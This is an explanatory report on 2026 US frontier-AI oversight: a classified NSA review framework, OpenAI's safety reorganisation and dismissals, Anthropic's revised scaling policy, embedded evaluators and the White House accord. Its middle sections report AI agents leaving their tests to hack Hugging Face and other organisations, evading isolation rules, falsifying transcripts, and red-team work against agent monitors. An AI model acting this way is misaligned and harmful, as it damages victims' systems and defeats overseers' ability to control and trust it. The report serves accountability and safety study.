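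The White House decided not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios published their account on 4 August in *Scoop* (2026). They said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several offices would take part in the review, during which the models would stay in high-security storage with detailed logs of everyone who used them.

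Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That should let testers avoid the trouble they had with o1 in 2024, but it leaves companies less time to fix any problems the testers find.

According to Axios, "employees would be limited from accessing models" while the government reviewed them. To Nolan, this seemed to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, developers have accepted a limit on their own internal use of unreleased models, which none of the American state laws requires. But "employees" may mean government employees, since the order asks for protection against theft by insiders.

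The framework leaves out open models. This does little to change what the American government knows about Chinese ones, because Alibaba and Moonshot AI are very unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said of Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool." The omission matters more for American open models, which nobody can recall after release.

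Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that he influenced the decision. Some developers of open models don't welcome it because they fear that customers will prefer closed products that look approved by the government. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that administration officials told the industry they were considering an extension to open models.

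Companies that weren't at the meeting don't know the rules. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that these companies may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Even the companies that attended rely largely on memory, because officials did not let them photograph the document. On 9 September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still had questions about whom to contact, who would review their models and how to tell whether a model was covered. One source said that officials were in effect telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they made one. The framework also had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

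### Secrecy and the NSA's double role

Classifying a benchmark of hacking ability is reasonable. Publishing how a model compares with foreign intelligence services would reveal to those services what the NSA knows about them. Realistic test tasks may also contain unpatched flaws, and even harmless tasks lose their value once developers can train on them.

Companies have their own reasons to want secrecy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the order gives the federal government a copy of an unreleased frontier model, and it considered strong safeguards critical. A leak could give the model to a competitor or a foreign government before the developer had sold it to anyone. The Congressional Research Service added that collecting details of many models in federal systems could attract hackers.

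These reasons apply to test questions, intelligence and company data, but they don't explain why the White House kept the framework secret, including its rules on how companies apply and who reviews their models. Trump had classified the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official defended the decision to Axios, saying that just because things are unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to ...". UK AISI publishes the scores of named models on hacking tests, and the American government could do the same without revealing any of the tasks.

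People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Thierer has a point about predictability, since Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was public, while developers have to ask whether a classified threshold covers their models.

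The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected to the NSA director's double role. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. A threshold that is too low will burden ordinary products with reviews, while one that is too high will let dangerous models through without review. Few people outside the government could notice either error. In 2024, by contrast, anyone could spot the mismatched score in the published results for o1.

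The NSA also wants to use these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA's interest in using models for hacking doesn't necessarily make its tests inaccurate, and may well make them more thorough. But the NSA and a hospital may disagree about which flaws a developer should remove.

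The Brennan Center doubted that the agencies had enough people for the job. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from the agency's budget. The NSA had escaped steep cuts but lost leaders in a political purge in 2025. The Treasury understands threats to banks, but the Brennan Center thought it did not understand the wider risks of AI. Trump provided no new money with the order. The Brennan Center wanted Congress to set testing standards and a clear line of responsibility, and noted that only Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority.

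Another weakness is that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a pathogen or was good at deceiving its overseers. The "national security risks" in the August definition might cover more than hacking, but nobody outside the process can check. Companies and CAISI can still test for these other dangers, but CAISI had lost its permission to publish, so the public would have to rely on the companies for the results.

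As a remedy, Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess developers' models. These research organisations work almost entirely for the government but are not part of it. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers for money. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

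Liu acknowledged that another assessor would take time and resources, but she thought this manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be a bigger problem than money. If the government has at most 30 days with a model, a week-long outside assessment would use almost a quarter of them, unless the assessors work alongside the NSA's testers.

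The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the NSA sponsors one of the centres on Liu's list, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. That centre's staff could catch a technical mistake, but they might hesitate to tell their sponsor that its whole approach was wrong. The centres' reports would presumably be classified too, so Congress could read them but the public could not.

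Liu also recommended that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could compare itself with the companies that were accepted. Publishing the criteria would cost far less than new assessors, and officials could do it without revealing anything about the benchmark.

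## What became of company safety teams in 2026

Most safety work stayed inside the companies in 2026, but OpenAI changed who supervised it and Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. While the NSA was setting up its tests that summer, OpenAI was reorganizing the staff who already tested its models. The Financial Times reported that the company had closed its team for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. Several safety leaders also resigned, so safety work seemed to be leaving the companies just as the state took it up.

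### OpenAI's changes from February to August

The first change came to light in February, when Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven members to other teams. Sam Altman had announced the team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, so the change had little to do with testing. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in early July, according to Gizmodo.

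In July Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems, including the tests for dangerous capabilities, since 2024, left at the end of the month. Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety staff under a research leader.

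The disputed change concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models under the company's Preparedness Framework. The team had already had several leaders, including Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who gave up management in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI advertised for a new head that December and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its subjects, such as biological risk and cyber-attacks, to senior staff in existing teams. Scandinaro stayed to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

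OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Constantin noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that nobody disputes this arrangement.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as a "team". The Financial Times meant a central group that assessed catastrophic risks as a whole. OpenAI seems to mean everyone who does preparedness work, wherever they sit, as long as they share a superior. By that definition, a company could hardly ever close a team without abandoning the work. OpenAI's denial also omits what outsiders would most want to know, such as how many people still do these tests full time and who combines their results into one judgement before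 a release.

The best public figure for OpenAI's safety staff is about 200 people. Zico Kolter, who heads the committee with the final say on releases, gave that number during the legal battle between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He listed Preparedness alongside teams for guardrails and evaluations, alignment, the rules for model behaviour, and investigations. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job when OpenAI split up the Preparedness work. A new count on the same basis as Kolter's would show whether the safety staff had shrunk.

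### Whether safety staff need their own team

Chen justified the merger in a memo that PYMNTS quoted. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles were much shorter, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to influence model and product decisions earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

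A model in training might learn to pass programming tests by editing the tests. A safety researcher who works with the training staff may notice within days and get them to change what the model is rewarded for. A separate team that receives the finished model weeks later can recommend a filter or more training, but either might delay the launch. If new models come out every few weeks, a central team that reviews all of them may also hold up releases.

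The objection is that the people who can fix a model most easily are also under the most pressure to finish it. The newsletter aidatumpoint pointed out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that safety staff now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. A tester who wants to hold back a model must therefore persuade managers whose research the delay would interrupt. The managers may well agree, but if they don't, the tester has no separate boss to argue the case.

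Dividing the work by subject can also leave dangers that span several subjects unchecked. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, the danger came from their hacking skill combined with their willingness to leave the test they had been given. A cyber specialist might rate the skill correctly but assume that somebody else was checking the willingness. Jain can consider both together, but she also has to run the rest of safety systems. Brockman later admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. OpenAI still had a central team when it made that mistake, so having one was evidently not enough to prevent it.

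Goryachev argued in a personal commentary that a framework makes a company take unwelcome decisions only if someone has the full-time job of running it. His example was OpenAI, which paused work on an unreleased model after its own assessment found that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. But OpenAI announced that pause on 7 August, a week after the team had reportedly closed. Either the dispersed staff could still get work stopped, or they relied on an assessment that the old team had mostly finished.

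The Preparedness team could never block a release because it only supplied evidence to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired that group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026. If the group had an independent chair who could take a disagreement with Chen to Kolter's committee, testers would have much of the protection a separate team offers.

None of this proves that OpenAI reorganised its safety staff to release models faster, and Gizmodo found no direct evidence for that explanation of Heidecke's exit. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that commercial leaders were leaving at the same time, including the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. One source told Axios that the company was removing underperforming leaders, while another told the Financial Times that staff worried OpenAI was not focused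 enough.

### The dismissals in October

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

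Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations, but it did not connect the dismissals with METR or with the attack.

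The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act, and another program can search those words for signs of cheating or sabotage. A model that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers would leave less text to monitor. Korbak and Balesni had warned in a 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that developers could easily lose this safeguard. At the time, Korbak worked at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about such concerns over GPT-6 Astra, and the three dismissed researchers denied leaking them.

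In a letter of 8 October, the fired researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring, honor its promise to embed outside evaluators, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping them. They also wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when they talked to outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

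Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because anyone who explains an incident to an outside investigator has to handle confidential information and may break a rule in the process. OpenAI could strengthen its case by telling the three in writing which disclosures broke which rule. Whatever the reason, METR depends on staff to tell it where to look, and those staff now know that a security guard walked METR's main contact out of the building.

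### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Anthropic kept its safety organisation but changed its most important promise. In 2023 it had promised to pause training or delay a release if the safeguards for a more dangerous model weren't ready. A new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

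Suppose Anthropic's tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the safeguards need three more months, and a competitor is two months behind. The 2023 policy called for a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic would first have to judge whether two months is a significant lead. A company can check its own safeguards, but it can only estimate a competitor's progress, and it has an interest in concluding that the competitor is close.

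Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while others went ahead. If only the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the most capable models. But a promise to pause only when well ahead of competitors offers little protection in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to skimp on safety. Other companies may also find it easier to drop their own promises once Anthropic has done so.

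Anthropic's board could always amend the policy, so the old promise was weaker than it looked. California's SB 53 didn't prevent the change either, because it only requires a developer to explain such changes.

In return, Anthropic added two public documents. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for future safeguards, and the company says it will grade itself against them. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models and the measures meant to contain them. Outside experts will review some of these reports with few or no redactions. Readers can now learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than they could in 2023, but they no longer have a clear rule to check its decisions against.

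Later in 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic moved engineers to security work. This work can make models harder to steal and help contain agents. It does not replace the people who judge whether a model is safe to release, and it may take skilled engineers away from other safety projects.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about the other large American developers. There seem to be no public reports from 2026 of Google DeepMind closing a safety team or of a series of named employees resigning. Its teams may have been more stable, or its staff may have talked less to reporters.

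The closest comparison for Meta is from May 2025, when NPR reported that the company planned to have software do up to 90% of its reviews of product changes for risks such as harm to privacy. Those reviews do not test for biological weapons or loss of control, and there seems to be no public count of the people at Meta who do such tests.

The evidence about xAI is thin but worrying. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people from its small safety staff had left in the preceding weeks. The next month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies for reassuring outsiders. This is the most extreme form of the argument for integration. But if safety is nobody's main job, outsiders have no one to ask whether the tests took place.

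### Who left and where they went

The table lists people who left or changed jobs in 2026, along with two earlier leavers from OpenAI whose next jobs are known.

| Person | Former role | Left | Next known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit |
| Andrea Vallone | Led safety research on mental health, OpenAI | Late 2025 | Anthropic |
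| Collin Burns | Researcher, Anthropic | By 2026 | CAISI, which later removed him |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | February 2026 | OpenAI, as head of Preparedness |
| Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, OpenAI | July 2026 | Not known |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Had led safety teams, OpenAI | July 2026 | Not known |
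| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems, OpenAI | July 2026 | Not known |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics, OpenAI | August 2026 | Not known |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | Not known |
| Tomek Korbak | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Dismissed, autumn 2026 | Not known |
| Mikita Balesni | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Dismissed, autumn 2026 | Not known |
| Jasmine Wang | Safety programme manager, OpenAI | Dismissed, autumn 2026 | Not known |

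Of these thirteen people, two went to a rival company, one to a non-profit and one to the government. The list can't show how often safety staff make each kind of move, because reporters write mostly about team leaders and people who resign in protest. A junior tester who joins UK AISI rarely makes the news. OpenAI also gets far more coverage than its competitors.

People from state bodies also take roles at AI companies. Korbak had moved from a state evaluator to OpenAI, and Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while still advising CAISI. Pay is one reason to expect more such moves, because governments can rarely match what frontier developers offer, especially when a developer's shares are about to become tradable.

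### Speaking out while still employed

Some staff tried to change the industry without resigning. They signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the speed of AI development. An earlier letter, *A Right to Warn*, had asked for the freedom to raise concerns.

A public letter about the pace of AI development falls largely outside SB 53's whistleblower protection, because it doesn't report a specific danger to an employer or the authorities. Older laws may offer a little protection. California forbids employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activities, and a call for government action might count as political activity. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes most managers, and a court might not regard the pace of AI development as a working condition.

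The October dismissals show another gap. If Korbak warned his superiors about a specific catastrophic risk, SB 53 probably covered that warning. It is less clear that the law would cover a conversation with METR, which is neither his employer nor a public authority. An employee who sued would also have to show that the protected warning contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Many employees would stay silent, or settle long before a court decided these questions.

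The prospect of losing shares can also discourage employees from criticizing their company, even without a threat like the one OpenAI withdrew in 2024. Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit shares they have not yet earned. OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, so even a small holding might be worth more than years of salary.

### How much moved to the state

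Governments gained some experienced people in 2026, but the known moves don't show a mass departure from companies into public service. Developers still ran the tests, and state evaluators repeated some of them. Companies also kept authority over releases. OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to the research managers, and Anthropic gave itself more room to continue when its safeguards were late.

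The companies shared more information through Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's access to OpenAI's records. Much of it went to the public and non-profit evaluators instead of the state, and most of it depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic can rewrite its policy again, and the staff OpenAI dismissed feared that it would end METR's access next.

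## July to September 2026: agent incidents, outside investigators and the White House accord

METR was examining OpenAI's records because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, after reaching the internet without permission during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's models had also entered outside organisations' systems during tests since April, and UK AISI had a smaller incident in late July. Few laws required anyone to report such incidents, so the public depended on victims to notice them and developers to disclose them.

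### Who found out, and who was told

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and told law enforcement before OpenAI connected the activity with its own tests. The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face's security had been weaker, both companies might have taken much longer to notice.

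OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Several of its researchers later told outside investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Staff had watched agents get round the rules meant to keep them apart, and there was no established way to warn people outside the company, though this doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI foresaw an attack on another company.

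OpenAI was fairly open about the incident once it knew of its role. It announced that role within days, gave a talk about the incident at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main cause was an internal research model that the company had never intended to release. A government test shortly before a product launch, like those in 2024 or under Executive Order 14409, would probably not have included that model.

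Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic may have found the incidents late rather than kept quiet about them. Either way, an organisation can't repair a weakness or check for stolen data until it knows about the intrusion.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the admissions following the Hugging Face attack included the hacking of an Australian government website. The case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Notice came late, and a parliamentary hearing followed. A hearing can make a company explain itself in public, but only after someone has told parliament about the incident.

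The new state laws would have been of limited help. Most categories of reportable incident in California's law require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, and only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules. All these rules concern reports to officials, and none requires a developer to notify an organisation its agents have attacked.

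In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. No court has tested that count, but if it is roughly right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

### What METR and Redwood Research could see

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. On 29 July it agreed on seven questions with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or concealed anything. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

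OpenAI also set the period the investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the following week, when agents compromised part of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI was investigating properly. Readers could therefore learn a good deal from the report about the agents but very little about the people who ran them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's promises to state attorneys general, pointed out that employees had decided how to test the model, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume.

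The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of an intrusion, so they couldn't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had visited the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set. The investigators could then estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

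The investigators spoke to nine researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's computer systems themselves or question the model mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own staff from accessing that model. The investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out having missed larger changes.

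Many of the transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of those they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

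OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had not seen OpenAI's own report before it came out, so their work did not confirm it.

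METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A more serious pressure was the risk that a harsh process would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware of this risk and that it affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't have had to consider it.

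A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted a neutral body to have "NTSB-level access". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes and can subpoena evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more modest proposal from METR. Companies would keep a systematic record of incidents, and outsiders would ideally investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

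### The promise of embedded evaluators

An investigation after an attack comes too late to protect the victim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model would also have been too late to catch the Hugging Face incident, because the danger arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer over a longer period and can study unfinished models, read internal records and ask staff how they responded to a warning.

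Dario Amodei promised on 12 September to bring such evaluators into Anthropic. He wrote that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day and promised "employee-like access". OpenAI later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In private negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

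The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea was to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but very few organisations can do the work, and an evaluator that works with several developers can tell which has the weakest precautions. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

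By December the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
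| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Less access and fewer publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, looking for models that undermine their controls | OpenAI decides which employees they may freely interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
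| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the closest to what Amodei promised. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted content, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports and published the reviews. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has weaker terms, which Anthropic said it would consider expanding after the current review.

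The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November fall well short of Altman's pledge. The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's complete findings. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because such a model led the attack on Hugging Face.

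Apollo Research also secured a right to explain the limits of its work in public, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rules on conversations with employees are tighter. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

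OpenAI has reasons for this, since an offhand remark may be wrong and publishing an error could mislead investors as well as the public. But an employee reporting that a manager ignored a warning would have to do so with the company's knowledge, and OpenAI had dismissed staff a few weeks earlier over what it called mishandling of sensitive information. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

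Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves evaluators' staff and sets different terms for each group. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article described match what the evaluators announced. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for inviting them without being forced to. His main criticism was that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. Among other gaps, he noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

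In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also revealed some. Staff who build a monitor may overlook ways to evade it, so an outsider can find such weaknesses even without full access.

### Who pays the evaluators

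An evaluator paid by a developer has a reason to please that developer. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, though OpenAI covers computing costs. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, as it announced in August. Smaller evaluators may not find such donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators needed a viable business model.

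Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture therefore has more to lose from a hostile report than the evaluation fee. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators argued that nobody embedded in a developer should have other significant business with it. They also asked for broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

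Before choosing Goodfire as an assessor, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have refused to sell. Thezvi thought Goodfire's work for OpenAI looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair because its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire may make the models safer, but it can hardly be the one to assure the public that they are safe.

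An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on developers for access, and its reputation rests partly on having seen what others have not. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A law could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing access to any qualified evaluator. Developers could also pay into a common fund, with someone else choosing which evaluator examines each company.

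### The four steps of the White House accord

The accord of 29 September left these terms to the companies. President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text.

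| Step | Who carries it out | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop them from hacking | The company's engineers | The company's executives |
| An internal team that checks the controls and gets faults fixed | The company's safety or security staff | The company's executives |
| An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | An outside body that the company chooses | The company, under its contract with that body |
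| An independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that faults are fixed | Directors | The rest of the board and, in some cases, shareholders |

The accord gives no official the power to inspect any of this. It contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor chooses a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves. Trump later created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, but this did not make the accord law.

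The value of each step depends on the company. OpenAI already had safety staff and a committee with the final say on releases, so outside assessment was the main addition. xAI, with its small safety staff, would have to change much more. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, who called the accord a significant step forward, controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors, including those on an independent committee.

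A few outside bodies can act under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so it might sue a developer that falsely advertised an independent audit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, which gives them leverage over its board that they don't have over Google's or Meta's. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reported that Trump described the accord as corporate "self-policing".

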